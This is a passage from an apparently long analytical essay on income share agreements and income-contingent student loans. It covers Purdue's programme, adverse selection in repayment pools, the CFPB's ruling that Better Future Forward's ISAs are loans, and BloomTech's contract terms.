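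Earlier research had found less moral hazard. Chapman and Leigh detected clustering in a sample of Australian tax returns but judged it small. Britton and Gruber (2020), in *Do income contingent student loans reduce labor supply?*, found no reduction in work among English borrowers. Both countries' results may be right, because English payments start from zero at the repayment threshold and rise gradually, so a borrower gains very little by earning just under it.

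Fixed repayments also affect which jobs people choose. In *Moral Hazard and the Sustainability of Income-Driven Repayment Plans*, Fu, Li and Zafar asked US students to choose between jobs under different repayment plans. Under the standard fixed plan, 36% chose jobs that would build their skills less than the jobs they would otherwise have picked.

Fixed payments also lead to missed payments. In *The Impact of Income-Driven Repayment on Student Borrower Outcomes*, Herbst (2023) used the random order in which a US loan company's automatic dialler called borrowers to measure the effect of switching to payments based on income. Those who switched became 22 percentage points less likely to fall behind.

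### The US plan of 2026

Bill Clinton, who had financed part of his Yale Law School education through the Tuition Postponement Option, introduced income-based payments on U.S. federal student loans as president in the 1990s. Later administrations added more plans, and a federal court held the most generous of them unlawful in 2024. A July 2025 law replaced most of these plans. Under a final rule from the U.S. Department of Education (2026), students taking out new loans from 1 July 2026 can choose either fixed payments over 10 to 25 years or the income-based Repayment Assistance Plan.

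Under the Repayment Assistance Plan, a borrower earning up to $10,000 a year pays $10 a month. A borrower earning between $10,000 and $20,000 pays 1% of total income, and the rate rises by one percentage point with every further $10,000, up to 10% for incomes above $100,000. Each dependent child reduces the payment by $50 a month, though never below $10. The government cancels any balance left after 30 years of payments.

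It also keeps the balance from growing the way the debts of Yale's cohorts did. A single borrower who owes $30,000 at 6% and earns $25,000 is charged $1,800 in interest for the year but pays only 2% of income, or $500. The government waives the other $1,300 of interest and takes $500 off the balance, because it guarantees that small payments reduce the debt by up to $50 a month.

The payment schedule, however, has the flaw that Australia had just removed. The percentage applies to all income, so a borrower with no children pays $2,000 on an income of $50,000 and $2,500 on $50,001. At $100,000, one more dollar of income adds $1,000 to the payment. De Silva's results suggest that some Americans will keep their incomes just below these steps, especially if they can choose their hours and do not expect to repay in full. Each step is one percentage point, compared with three or four at the Australian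 threshold, but there are nine steps, one at every $10,000 from $20,000 to $100,000.

De Silva told Waikar (2025), in *What If Student Loan Payments Were Tied to Your Paycheck?*, that cancellation after a fixed term further encourages people to lower their incomes as the date approaches. In the model, cancellation also makes borrowers worse off overall, because to keep the total cost the same, the government has to collect more from younger borrowers, who are shorter of cash.

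The new plan protects low earners less than Australia's scheme because borrowers must pay something however little they earn. The U.S. Department of Education estimates that the rule as a whole, including its new borrowing limits, will reduce the net cost of federal student loans by $409 billion, counting loans made up to 2035.

The borrowing limits affect graduate students most. Grad PLUS loans let them borrow up to the full cost of their course, but the government no longer makes these loans to new borrowers. Students who already had one can generally keep borrowing for up to three years. Everyone else can borrow at most $20,500 a year for most graduate degrees, or $50,000 for professional degrees such as medicine and law. A new medical student whose course costs $70,000 a year must find the other $20,000 elsewhere.

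## Purdue's programme and the thin private market

Purdue University, a public university in Indiana, ran the best-known American ISA programme of recent decades. In spring 2015 its president, Mitch Daniels, told a House subcommittee that it would be good if the university did something with ISAs, and the strong press interest that followed persuaded him to try. The two officials he asked to set up the programme agreed at once, then looked up the term on their phones after leaving the office. Kevin Mumford, a Purdue economist, told this story to Horn in *The Effectiveness of Purdue's Income Share Agreement Program* (2025).

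Purdue called the programme Back a Boiler, after its sports teams, the Boilermakers. It hired Vemo Education, a private company, to write and administer the contracts. According to the Purdue Research Foundation, 160 students received money in the first year, 2016–17. In autumn 2019, the number of contracts was more than 25% higher than a year before, as the foundation announced in *Record number of Purdue students participate in income share agreement program* (2019). By the time Purdue stopped in 2022, it had advanced $20.8 million. At the early average of about $13,000 each, that is roughly 1,600 contracts in six years, at a university with 33,500 undergraduates.

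The programme was small partly because few students qualified. Applicants had to use up their grants, scholarships and federal student loans first. Purdue meant the ISA to replace the private loans or Parent PLUS loans (federal loans that a parent takes out and must repay) that students turned to next. The ISA needed no co-signer, and Purdue rejected applicants on credit grounds only if they had a bankruptcy or a debt in collection.

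### A price for each field of study

For each $10,000 received, a Purdue graduate owed between 2.5% and 5.4% of income for 80 to 116 months (Mumford, 2020, *Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement*). The terms depended only on the student's major and year of study. Purdue sorted majors into eight groups by expected earnings and charged the high-earning groups less. According to a press article quoted in LittleSis' *Vemo Education and Purdue University did/do business*, chemical engineering students in their final year owed 2.57% for a little over seven years, while English majors in their final year owed 4.52% for nearly ten. On a salary of $50,000, the engineer would pay $1,285 a year and the English graduate $2,260.

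Recipients made no payments while they earned less than $20,000 a year. Total payments were capped at 2.5 times the sum advanced, later 2.3 times, and nobody could commit more than 15% of their income across all their contracts. Time spent looking for work counted towards the term, but time in graduate school or caring for family paused the term and could delay its end by up to five years.

Purdue tried to set prices so that a typical graduate would pay about as much as under a Parent PLUS loan. Mumford gives the example of a mathematics major who took $10,000 and owed 3% of income for eight years. At the average starting salary of $66,287, the payments would total about $15,900 if pay never rose. The Parent PLUS loan would cost $1,595 a year for ten years, or $15,950. But pay usually rises, and if it grows by 2% a year, the ISA costs about $17,070, paid over eight years instead of ten.

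### Who accepted the offer

In the first two years, students had to apply to find out what percentage of their income they would owe. Mumford could therefore observe nearly everyone seriously interested in the programme, including those who saw the terms and declined. Students accepted 442 of Purdue's 860 offers.

Mumford found no sign of strong adverse selection in grades or test scores. If it were present, weaker students should have accepted the ISA and stronger ones declined, but those who accepted had slightly higher grades than those who declined and almost the same scores on the SAT, the US college admissions test. The two groups also had similar attitudes to debt and risk. Those who accepted reported that their parents were less involved in their finances and less willing to co-sign a loan, so some may have chosen the ISA because they could not use the Parent PLUS loan.

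Mumford did find selection between majors. Among majors that paid the same percentage of their income, students were about six percentage points less likely to accept for each extra $10,000 that graduates of their major typically earned. Raising the percentage by one point, say from 4% to 5%, made students between 9 and 23 percentage points less likely to accept, depending on how Mumford adjusted for their major.

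After graduation, participants reported starting salaries about $4,750 lower than those of similar graduates in the same major who had declined. Mumford thought moral hazard was the more likely explanation but could not rule out that people who already preferred lower-paid work had chosen the ISA. The incentive looks too weak to explain such a large gap. A participant with average terms and an average advance owed about 5% of income, so taking a job that paid $4,750 less would reduce payments by only about $240 a year. But when Mumford surveyed applicants, the two groups expected nearly the same starting salary. The salary comparison also covers only 182 graduates. When Mumford adjusts for the average pay in each major instead of comparing graduates within the same major, the gap shrinks to about $2,500, which could be due to chance.

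The programme may have helped some students finish their degrees. The 2022 version of Mumford's *Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement* reports that participants were three percentage points more likely to graduate, and that the difference was nearly 17 points for Hispanic students. Mumford told Horn that many participants were juniors or seniors who had reached the federal borrowing limit and might otherwise have had to leave for a semester to earn money.

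### What graduates paid and why Purdue stopped

Mumford's 2020 paper projected that more than 90% of applicants would pay less in total with a Parent PLUS loan than with the ISA. But Mumford's later study of repayments up to 2024 found that between 58% and 74% of participants had paid less under the ISA than they would have on the loan, according to *Promising New Insights From Purdue University's ISA Program* (Pollack, 2025). The range depends on whether borrowers would have paused their loan payments whenever they paused their ISA payments. Pollack, who works for Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of finance, expects the share to fall somewhat as incomes rise. The two results measure different things, because the projection followed graduates for ten years, while the later study counted payments on contracts that were often unfinished, during a period that included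 the pandemic.

Graduates who had paid less started at salaries of around $55,000, and those who had paid more started $8,000 to $12,000 higher. Some of the highest earners reached the cap, and newspapers ran stories about graduates who felt they had overpaid. Insight Into Academia's *The Promise and Peril of Income-Share Agreements* also reports that students and families complained that the terms were less straightforward and affordable than they had expected.

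The Student Borrower Protection Center (2022), an advocacy group, called the contracts unlawful private loans and asked for refunds. Purdue's disclosure form had "this is not a loan" at the top, a position that regulators were by then rejecting. In *Purdue Must Stop Illegally Profiting at Students' Expense*, the same group accused the university of steering students into expensive debt to benefit wealthy investors. But Mumford describes the investors as mostly foundations that wanted to get the programme started and did not expect much profit. The payments support the point about profit, since Mumford estimates that the return so far is a little under 6% a year, though it may rise because graduates' best-paid years are still to come. Mumford told Horn that a programme with such a low return had little to offer investors.

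Purdue suspended new contracts in June 2022. The university told Tamez-Robledo (2022), in *Purdue University Suspends Income-Share Agreements, Its Loan Alternative*, that Vemo was leaving the business and that its replacement, Launch Servicing, managed existing contracts but did not write new ones. That explains the timing but not why Purdue never found another company. Mumford gave Horn three further reasons. Daniels was stepping down, and the next president did not champion ISAs. Demand was low because the university had given federal pandemic relief to the same students who might have wanted an ISA. The law was also uncertain.

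Other colleges were closing their programmes too. The Hechinger Report's *Twilight of income share agreements to pay for college* described mounting lawsuits, new government restrictions and mixed satisfaction among students. Few colleges had ever offered ISAs, and the head of the National Association of Student Financial Aid Administrators noted in the association's *Purdue Backs Off Income-Share Agreements* that they got a lot of attention for something so uncommon.

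### What students know that funders don't

Herbst and Hendren think the market is small because students know more about their own prospects than funders do. Their evidence comes from the survey that asked first-year students about their expectations and followed up five years later. Two students may look identical to a funder, with the same college, course, test scores and family background, but one expects to earn $80,000 and the other $40,000. If the more optimistic student in such pairs usually does earn more, the students' answers contain information that the funder lacks.

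Survey answers record beliefs imperfectly because some respondents guess, round, or misread the question. Students could therefore know a good deal about their future earnings even if their answers predict those earnings poorly. Herbst and Hendren allow for this noise when they estimate how widely expectations differ among students with similar observable characteristics.

Students' private knowledge of their likely earnings can cost the funder money. Suppose a funder sets a percentage of income that a student with typical expectations would only just accept. Students who look the same to the funder but expect to earn less will also accept, because they expect to pay less. The funder's income then depends on the average earnings of students with typical or lower expectations.

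A typical student must expect to repay an estimated $1.64 per dollar received, which means that this group repays, on average, only about 61 cents for every dollar the typical student repays. For $10,000, the typical student would have to expect to repay $16,400 in present value. The extra $6,400 would cover losses on other people, and it is more than the insurance is worth to the student.

A funder could tie payments to something other than earnings, such as finishing the degree or having a job. Herbst and Hendren found that students had private knowledge about these outcomes too, and about whether they would repay their loans.

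Purdue's experience doesn't refute this account. Mumford tested mainly for differences that a university can see, such as grades, whereas Herbst and Hendren are concerned with those it can't. Purdue's students had also spent at least a year at university and chosen a major, and switching into engineering or science was difficult, so a funder could predict their earnings better than a first-year student's. Mumford warned that the result probably would not carry over to programmes that admit first-year students, and expected strong adverse selection at Purdue if everyone had paid the same percentage.

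### How a pool unravels

Friedman's scheme shows how quickly the price can rise. In a pool of 120 students on the same terms as before, each receives $10,000. Half will earn $40,000 above the income threshold, and the other half will earn nothing above it. To earn 5% interest over 20 years, the funder must charge about 4% of earnings above the threshold, or $1,605 a year for each student who exceeds it.

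A fixed loan at 7% over the same 20 years costs $944 a year. A student who cares only about average cost will prefer the loan if their chance of success is above 59%, the point at which that chance times $1,605 exceeds $944. Suppose 40 of the 60 future high earners are that confident and leave. Only 20 of the remaining 80 students will pay anything, so the percentage has to double.

| Future high earners in the pool | Students who will pay nothing | Percentage needed | High earner's yearly payment | Chance of success above which the loan is cheaper |
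|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 4.0% | $1,605 | 59% |
| 20 | 60 | 8.0% | $3,210 | 29% |
| 10 | 60 | 14.0% | $5,617 | 17% |
| 0 | 60 | No percentage is enough | – | – |

At 8%, the loan is cheaper for anyone who thinks their chance of success is above 29%, so students who were content with the original terms now have a reason to leave. If ten of them leave, the percentage rises to 14%. Cautious students will stay longer than the last column suggests because they value the protection, and some students misjudge their chances. If enough students stay, the pool can settle at a high price. Otherwise it shrinks until only people who will never pay are left.

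### Keeping high earners in

Purdue priced by field of study, which lets the funder use some of the information that students have. A chemical engineer has less reason to leave if the price reflects a chemical engineer's salary. Pollack reports that the sums repaid were fairly similar across majors, which suggests that Purdue set its prices well. But students in badly paid fields give up a larger percentage of a smaller income.

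Critics also feared that such prices would disadvantage Black and Hispanic students, who are less common in the best-paid majors. The repayment data do not show this so far. Hispanic students are more common among those who paid less than the loan would have cost than among those who paid more, and Black students are equally common in both groups. Finer price groups would reduce selection further but, like Pave's individual forecasts, would provide less insurance.

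A compulsory pool would keep the percentage in the example at 4%, because nobody could leave. The students who would have left would pay $661 a year more than with the 7% loan. A private funder cannot force them to join. A university could make the contract a condition of enrolment, but applicants with good prospects might then go elsewhere. A government could make joining compulsory and collect the share through the tax system, as Australia does with its loans, but people could still earn less or emigrate.

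A payment cap makes the contract less frightening to students who expect to earn well, because it limits the total they can owe. If the funder in the example adopts Purdue's original cap of 2.5 times the advance, the most any student pays falls from about $32,100 to $25,000. To make up the difference, the funder has to raise the share of income it collects from 4% to about 7.4%. High earners then finish paying in the ninth year, but their implied interest rate rises from about 15% to 25%, which would put off a student who compares rates.

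A cap also limits how much adverse selection the funder can withstand without losing money. If only a quarter of the students pay, and none pays more than 2.5 times the advance, the funder collects at most 62.5 cents per dollar advanced, even if it raises the percentage of income it takes. If the other students pay nothing, at least 40% must pay the maximum for the funder to break even.

Herbst and Hendren favour subsidy, and estimate that using government money to open these missing markets would significantly increase welfare. Their own figure allows a rough estimate of the cost. If the typical student repaid one dollar in present value for each dollar received, that student and those with lower expectations would together repay about 61 cents per dollar on average, and the subsidy would have to cover the other 39. The gap would be smaller if the better terms attracted students with higher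 expectations.

Donors can also provide a subsidy by accepting a low return. Mumford argues that a university should treat an ISA fund as a cheap way to keep students enrolled, since it gets most of the money back, which it would not with a scholarship. Friedman objected that subsidised training attracts people whose pay rises by less than the training costs, but this objection is weaker for students who need one more year to complete a degree.

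### The market after the federal lending limits

Private ISAs compete with subsidised federal student loans, which already offer payments based on income. They have therefore mostly gone to people who cannot get those terms, such as parents, non-citizens and students on some short courses. The Philadelphia Fed's *Insights from Recent Research on Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment* gives this competition as one reason why ISAs have remained a niche market compared with ordinary private loans.

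The new limits on federal lending, including the end of Grad PLUS, leave more room for private finance. Pollack told Horn that the limits would affect about one in ten students, and saw an opening for ISAs because private lenders rarely reduce payments when a borrower's income falls. Dimino, Hall and Rounds (2025) recommend well-regulated ISAs for graduate students in *Financing Graduate Training for the Next Generation*, a report for the think tank Third Way. In 2025, Illinois passed a law to regulate ISAs.

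Despite these arguments for a revival, there was little sign of one by the end of 2025. Dimino and colleagues name three examples of ISAs in higher education. Purdue's programme closed to new students in 2022 and the University of Utah's pilot ended in 2023, leaving only the nonprofit Better Future Forward. Mumford thought Purdue might decide differently if it reconsidered, but reported no plan for it to do so.

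Ordinary lenders moved faster. Sallie Mae, one of the largest private student lenders, expects the changes to add $4.5 billion to $5 billion a year to its lending. The lower figure is more than 200 times what Purdue advanced in six years.

Lenders most want to lend to students in medicine and law, who borrow heavily but rarely default. If those students take fixed loans, an ISA fund for graduate courses will start without many of the high earners it needs. Its best remaining customers may be students like those Purdue reached, who have good prospects but nobody to co-sign. Pollack says 95% of private student loans require a co-signer, so lenders turn away some people for reasons that have little to do with their future earnings.

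## Better Future Forward and the ruling that these contracts are loans

Better Future Forward is the only nonprofit that Dimino and colleagues found still offering ISAs in American higher education. In September 2021, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer lending law, concluded that Better Future Forward's ISAs were loans and that the nonprofit had misled students by telling them otherwise. This is the main federal decision on how to classify ISAs.

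Better Future Forward was a small funder. It reported that it had financed over 170 students since autumn 2017, and that almost 90% of them had graduated or were still enrolled (Better Future Forward, 2021). The students lived in Minnesota, Wisconsin and the Chicago area, and used the money for costs that other aid did not cover.

### A cap that grew like a loan balance

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2021) describes two contracts that Better Future Forward had offered since 2019. The Boost ISA advanced $1,000 to $2,500, and the Opportunity ISA advanced $2,500 to $35,000. Students had to spend the money on tuition, fees and other costs of attending college. They then owed a percentage of their income in every month when they earned above a threshold of $40,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The obligation ended after 20 years, including months without a payment. Better Future Forward said the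 obligation also ended after 120 payments.

A student could finish paying sooner by reaching the payment cap. Most ISAs set the cap at a fixed multiple of the advance, but Better Future Forward's grew over time. The cap on a Boost ISA started at the amount advanced and grew by 7%, while the cap on an Opportunity ISA started at 110% of the advance and grew by 4.5%. The CFPB wrote that this growth worked "in exactly the same way that interest adds money" to a loan balance.

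Suppose a graduate took $10,000 under an Opportunity ISA and owes 5% of a steady $50,000 income, and that the 4.5% is a yearly rate. The graduate pays $2,500 a year and reaches the cap just after the fifth payment, having paid $12,533 in total. An income-contingent loan with an opening balance of $11,000 and 4.5% interest would produce the same payments. England's student loans also end after a fixed number of years, so the 20-year limit does not distinguish the contract from a loan either.

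Contracts from 2017 to 2019 looked more like other ISAs. The student paid a share of income for a set term, usually 96 or 144 months, and months without a payment could extend the term by up to 60 months. To leave early, the student paid a monthly sum fixed in the contract, multiplied by the number of months remaining.

### How the CFPB got from a promise to a loan

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to state the cost of credit in standard terms, and Regulation Z contains the detailed rules. The CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* defines credit as the right to pay an existing debt later, or to take on a new debt and pay it later. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 uses a similar definition but adds the right to buy property or services and pay later.

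The CFPB decided that Better Future Forward's students had incurred a debt and deferred paying it, so the ISAs were credit under both laws. The two funds that made the advances were creditors because, in the past calendar year, each had signed more than 25 contracts that carried a finance charge or were payable in more than four instalments. A relative who finances one student this way would not normally be a creditor.

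Credit is a "private education loan" when a lender extends it expressly for the costs of study after high school and it is not a federal student loan. Better Future Forward's contracts allowed students to spend the money only on these costs, so they were easy to classify as private education loans once they counted as credit. It was harder to show that a promise to share income is a debt, but the CFPB covered this in one sentence that quoted the definition.

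### The three violations

The CFPB found that Better Future Forward had deceived students. The organization's application forms stated "THIS IS NOT A LOAN", and Purdue's used similar words. Better Future Forward's approval forms also said that an ISA "does not create debt". The CFPB treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, so it did not have to show that any particular student had been confused. The label could matter because Better Future Forward's website recommended ISAs to people whose personal beliefs ruled out loans, and a student with a religious objection to interest would want to know that the cap grew by 4.5%.

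Better Future Forward committed a second violation by omitting required information. Regulation Z requires lenders to state the amount financed, the finance charge (the cost of the credit in dollars) and the annual percentage rate, and Better Future Forward stated none of them. It also did not warn borrowers that they may still have to repay a private education loan if they go bankrupt.

The annual rate would have been useful to the graduate in the example. It is about 8.0%, well above the 4.5% in the contract, because of the 10% that Better Future Forward added at the start. But that rate applies only to someone earning $50,000. A graduate who never earns more than the threshold pays nothing, which is a rate of −100%. Anyone who quotes a single rate for an ISA has to assume a future income, and the CFPB did not say in the order which income to assume. Better Future Forward said it was unclear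 how the disclosure rules applied to its contracts and that it would work with the CFPB to settle this.

The third violation was a prepayment penalty, a charge for repaying early, which the Truth in Lending Act bans on private education loans. A student who took $10,000 under an Opportunity ISA owed $11,000 if they repaid it at once. The table shows the cost of settling later for a student who has made no payments.

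| Time of settlement | Original cap | Implied annual rate | Cap without the extra 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $11,000 | – | $10,000 |
| After 1 year | $11,495 | 15.0% | $10,450 |
| After 5 years | $13,708 | 6.5% | $12,462 |
| After 10 years | $17,083 | 5.5% | $15,530 |

The extra 10% raises the annual rate most for people who settle early, but it also costs people who make their regular payments until they reach the cap. Without it, the graduate on $50,000 would pay $11,285 instead of $12,533. In that respect it resembles the upfront fee on an ordinary loan more than a charge for leaving early, so this finding is more open to dispute than the other two.

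It also has the largest consequences for other ISAs. If 10% is a penalty, a contract that lets people leave only by paying a cap of 2.5 times the advance imposes a much larger one. A student who took $10,000 would have to pay $25,000 to leave on the first day.

A ban on such charges also weakens the pooling that Friedman had in mind, in which successful people pay more than their own training cost. Without the 10% charge, Better Future Forward can earn at most 4.5% a year on any Opportunity ISA and earns less on graduates who never reach the cap, so its average return must be below 4.5%. A nonprofit with donors can accept that, but an investor who wants 12% would need a cap that grows by more than 12% a year, which would make the contract look like an expensive loan.

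### Remedies without a fine

The CFPB removed the extra 10% from every outstanding Opportunity ISA and had the growth recalculated as if the 10% had never been added. Better Future Forward had to stop telling students that its ISAs were not loans. It also had to write to everyone with an outstanding contract to explain the findings and provide the missing disclosures.

The CFPB did not fine Better Future Forward, explaining that it had acted in good faith and co-operated more than the law required. The organization agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. Some supporters of ISAs welcomed the decision because it could give the industry legal clarity, according to American Banker's *Why some backers of student lending product welcome CFPB crackdown*.

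### Can there be a debt if nobody has to repay?

Better Future Forward had argued that its product was not a loan because students whose income stayed below the threshold did not have to repay, according to the National Law Review's *Are Income Share Agreements Loans?* (2021). A graduate with an ISA who loses their job owes nothing for that month and has not missed a payment, whereas an ordinary borrower would still owe the instalment.

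Consumer advocates had already rejected this argument. In *Credit By Any Other Name*, Pearl and Shearer (2020) compared an ISA to getting a hamburger today and promising to pay for it on Tuesday. They added that income-based payments are not unique to ISAs, since most federal student loan borrowers can choose them too. This is a good answer in Better Future Forward's case. A federal borrower with a low income may also pay little and have the rest cancelled, but their debt is still considered a loan. Both arrangements have a balance that the person can clear.

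Schwartz's argument that an ISA is not a debt is stronger when the contract has no balance. Suppose the first $10,000 example, with 4% of income due for ten years, had no cap. The graduate earning $25,000 would still pay nothing, but the one earning $100,000 would pay $40,000 instead of $18,000. When they signed, nobody could say how much either owed, and neither could end the contract by paying a fixed sum. The argument is weaker for Better Future Forward's contracts, because their cap was a stated sum that grew like a balance with interest.

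The CFPB's order gives only limited guidance on such a contract. The CFPB classed Better Future Forward's older ISAs as credit even though they had no growing cap, so a growing cap was not essential to that classification. But those ISAs had a buy-out price that a student could calculate at any time.

A passage in the official commentary on Regulation Z helps the industry by excluding investment plans in which the party providing the money risks losing it. Its example is an investor who helps someone buy a home in return for part-ownership and a share of any gain or loss. Every lender without collateral can lose money when borrowers default, so the exclusion presumably means losses that the contract itself allows. The funder of an uncapped ISA takes that risk. But the investor in the example owns part of a house, whereas the ISA funder owns only a right to be paid by someone, which is closer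 to what a lender has. The CFPB did not discuss this exclusion in the order.

Much depends on the meaning of "debt", which neither the Truth in Lending Act nor Regulation Z defines. In December 2025, the CFPB discussed the term in an opinion on earned wage access, a service that lets workers draw their earned wages before payday. The opinion, *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products* (2025), relied on a law dictionary from 1968. Its definitions include "a sum of money due by certain and express agreement" and a financial obligation that one person owes to another. An uncapped ISA does not fit the first definition when the student signs, because the sum is unknown, but it arguably fits the second, because the student is already bound to pay a share of whatever they earn.

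The CFPB concluded in an opinion that some wage advances create no debt, because the worker has already earned the money and the provider gives up any claim against the worker if the deduction from the next paycheck falls short. The opinion applies only to wage advances, and its reasoning would be hard to extend to ISAs, because the student has not yet earned the income and the funder can pursue a graduate who earns enough but refuses to pay.

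Courts and regulators have often treated conditional obligations as loans. Sheppard Mullin's *California Regulator Signals New Scrutiny Of Student Lending Industry* (2021) gives as examples advances on pensions, lawsuit outcomes and a business's future sales. In each case the funder may get nothing back. According to Katten's *Training Repayment Agreements and the Federal Truth in Lending Act Case Update*, a federal judge in Tennessee let a Truth in Lending claim proceed over training costs that employees had to repay only if they left their jobs early.

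Recent rulings on other financial products also support treating them as loans. The National Consumer Law Center's *Courts Reject Claims that Payday Loan Apps Don't Offer Loans* (2026) lists federal decisions against wage-advance companies, including two from late 2025. The CFPB noted that at least five such decisions relied heavily on a proposed rule that the agency has since withdrawn. The closest comparison to equity in a person may be a contract that gives an investor a share in the value of someone's home. The National Consumer Law Center reports that in August 2025 a Massachusetts court refused to dismiss a case against Hometap, which offers these contracts, and rejected the company's argument that it had sold an option and not a loan. None of these cases involved an ISA, and in some the court decided only that the lawsuit could continue.

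Better Future Forward's newer contracts were therefore credit on any ordinary reading. An uncapped ISA from an outside investor is much less clearly credit under the Truth in Lending Act. A school that provides the training itself and collects a share of income later has a weaker argument that its contracts aren't credit, because the 2010 act also covers services that people buy now and pay for later. The CFPB later brought cases against BloomTech and Prehired, two companies that sold training.

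No judge tested the CFPB's reasoning about Better Future Forward. A consent order is a settlement with an agency, so it binds only the organisation that agreed to it and sets no precedent that courts must follow. Another funder with different terms could still contest the classification in court.

### California, the Education Department and Congress

California had reached the same conclusion a month earlier. Meratas, a company that ran ISA programmes for schools, had applied in April 2021 for a licence to service student loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *California DFPI announces agreement with program manager of income share agreements* (2021) reports that, in a settlement with Meratas, the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) found that ISAs made solely to finance postsecondary education were "student loans" under state law. The DFPI gave Meratas a conditional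 one-year licence, and Meratas agreed to report its ISAs as student loans.

California's regulator had a firmer basis than the CFPB for treating these contracts as loans. It used a state definition of credit that includes "contingent" obligations, which depend on a future event. Under that definition, even an uncapped ISA is credit, although repayment is uncertain.

Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers for the industry, presents Meratas as a company that sought a licence because the law was unclear, but Bulger and Lewis (2021) wrote that the settlement indicated a violation, because Meratas had collected on ISAs before it had a licence. In 2024 Meratas filed its annual report 25 days late, after five reminders and two warning letters, and agreed to surrender the licence under the California DFPI's *Consent Order* (2024).

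The US Department of Education adopted the CFPB's view in March 2022. The law on federal student aid takes its definition of a private education loan from the Truth in Lending Act, so an ISA that is a private education loan under one law is also one under the other. The Office of Postsecondary Education's *Income Share Agreements and Private Education Loan Requirements* (2022) reminded colleges that if they promote ISAs, they must provide disclosures, keep a code of conduct and choose any preferred lenders in the interest of borrowers. They also may not take a share of a lender's revenue. These rules apply to every college in the federal aid programmes, even for courses that do not qualify for aid.

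The notice also states that ISAs, like other private loans, have an interest rate and regular instalments. That fairly describes Better Future Forward's newer contracts, but not an ISA that takes an uncapped share of income.

In February 2025, Oregon told ISA providers that they needed a consumer finance licence, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review Student Lending*. An ISA of $50,000 or less from an unlicensed provider is void in Oregon, so the provider risks losing its whole claim. Illinois, where Better Future Forward finances students, passed a law on ISAs the same year.

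Congress could have settled the matter by writing rules for ISAs. Supporters lobbied for this in 2019, and the Senate bill from that year would have limited a person's combined share to 20% of income. The bill expired with that Congress, and funders still have to fit their contracts into rules written for loans.

### The position at the end of 2026

The order against Better Future Forward was due to end on 7 September 2026, five years after it took effect, unless the CFPB accused the nonprofit of breaking it. The CFPB has moved its announcement of the case to an archive and has become much less active. In its annual review, *Student Lending* (2026), the law firm Goodwin describes a reduction in federal enforcement and expects state authorities to do more. In *Letter from Senators Warren, Sanders to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the two US senators criticised the CFPB's weaker oversight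 of private student lenders.

ISAs can still legally be loans even though the order has ended. The definitions of credit and of a private education loan are still in force, and the CFPB's 2025 opinion exempts only certain wage advances. Students can also bring their own claims under the Truth in Lending Act. A member of the armed forces brought such a claim against a wage-advance company in Washington State, and in September 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to continue, according to Orrick's *District court denies earned wage access company's motion to dismiss* (2025).

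A capped ISA for study costs is therefore still very likely to count as a private education loan, but a state regulator or a student is now more likely than the CFPB to enforce the rules. An uncapped ISA still has an uncertain status under federal law but clearly counts as credit in California. Funders that operate nationally have to plan for the strictest states.

The ruling that ISAs are loans matters more now that new graduate students cannot get Grad PLUS loans. AEI's *Reconsidering Preferred Lender Lists*, published in October 2026, predicts that borrowers will ask their colleges for help with private lenders and examines whether the rules allow colleges to give it. The same rules apply when a college recommends an ISA instead of a bank.

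### What loan status gives the payer, and what it takes away

Loan status gives students a price they can compare with other offers and the right to repay early without a penalty. Under Regulation Z, they also have 30 days to accept a private education loan after approval, and three business days to cancel after receiving the final disclosures. *CFPB finds that income share agreements are credit products* (Mitzenmacher, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) points out that many other consumer laws apply.

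One of these is the ban on discrimination in lending, which could affect how funders choose students and set prices. Goodwin describes a settlement with a student lender whose automated rules allegedly rejected Black and Hispanic applicants disproportionately. Prices that vary by field of study, like Purdue's, could raise similar questions.

The main disadvantage appears in bankruptcy, which normally cancels unsecured debts, including obligations that depend on a future event. If an ISA were an ordinary contract, a person could usually get rid of it this way. But a court will cancel a student loan only if the borrower shows that repaying would cause "undue hardship".

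Counting an ISA as a student loan in bankruptcy mostly hurts graduates with a reasonable income and large other debts, because those earning less than the ISA's income threshold owe nothing anyway. Suppose a graduate earns $60,000, owes 5% of it under an ISA, and has $80,000 of debt from a failed business. Bankruptcy could cancel the business debt, but if the ISA counts as a student loan, the graduate may have to keep paying $3,000 a year.

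Bankruptcy law has its own list of student debts that are protected from cancellation, so the CFPB's classification of Better Future Forward's ISAs as loans does not by itself determine whether bankruptcy can cancel them. The list includes loans for study at colleges eligible for federal aid and loans from programmes funded by a nonprofit institution. Better Future Forward's ISAs could fall into either group. A loan for a course at a school outside the federal aid system may fall into neither, in which case bankruptcy could cancel it like any other debt.

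Better Future Forward had chosen not to oppose students who asked a bankruptcy court to cancel their ISAs, and the CFPB's order required it to continue that policy. It could not dispute a student's claim of undue hardship. Its students therefore got the protections of a loan without the usual difficulty of canceling a student loan in bankruptcy. The requirement ended with the order, and students then had to rely on Better Future Forward to keep the policy voluntarily.

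## BloomTech and Prehired, where the school held the claim

BloomTech and Prehired were for-profit American companies that trained students in return for a share of their later pay. Unlike Better Future Forward, which could not control how well colleges taught the students it financed, a training school controls its own teaching. If its income comes only from graduates' earnings, it has a reason to teach them well and help them find work. BloomTech advertised this as "Aligned Incentives" and told students "We don't get paid until you do".

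A school that charges $20,000 up front keeps the money even if the student never works in the field, while a school paid through a share of the student's earnings loses money if the student earns too little. An income share agreement also reassures people who cannot judge a course for themselves, because the school is risking its own money on the result.

### BloomTech's contract

BloomTech opened in San Francisco in 2017 as Lambda School and changed its name in 2022. It taught web development, data science and similar subjects in courses lasting six to nine months, usually for $20,000. Its students could not get federal aid. The CFPB's 2024 order against the company describes the contract that students signed between 2017 and 2022. A graduate owed 17% of pre-tax income in any month when they held a job related to the course and earned at least $50,000 a year. The obligation ended after 24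 payments, when payments totaled $30,000, or after five years, whichever came first.

A graduate on a steady $50,000 salary would pay $17,000 over two years, which is less than the $20,000 cash price. The agreement costs the same as paying cash at a salary of about $58,800, and payments reach the $30,000 cap at about $88,200. People who completed their contracts paid $24,000 on average. If the first payment came 13 months after enrolment, that implies an interest rate of about 9% a year. Someone who paid the full $30,000 over the same two years would pay about 22% a year.

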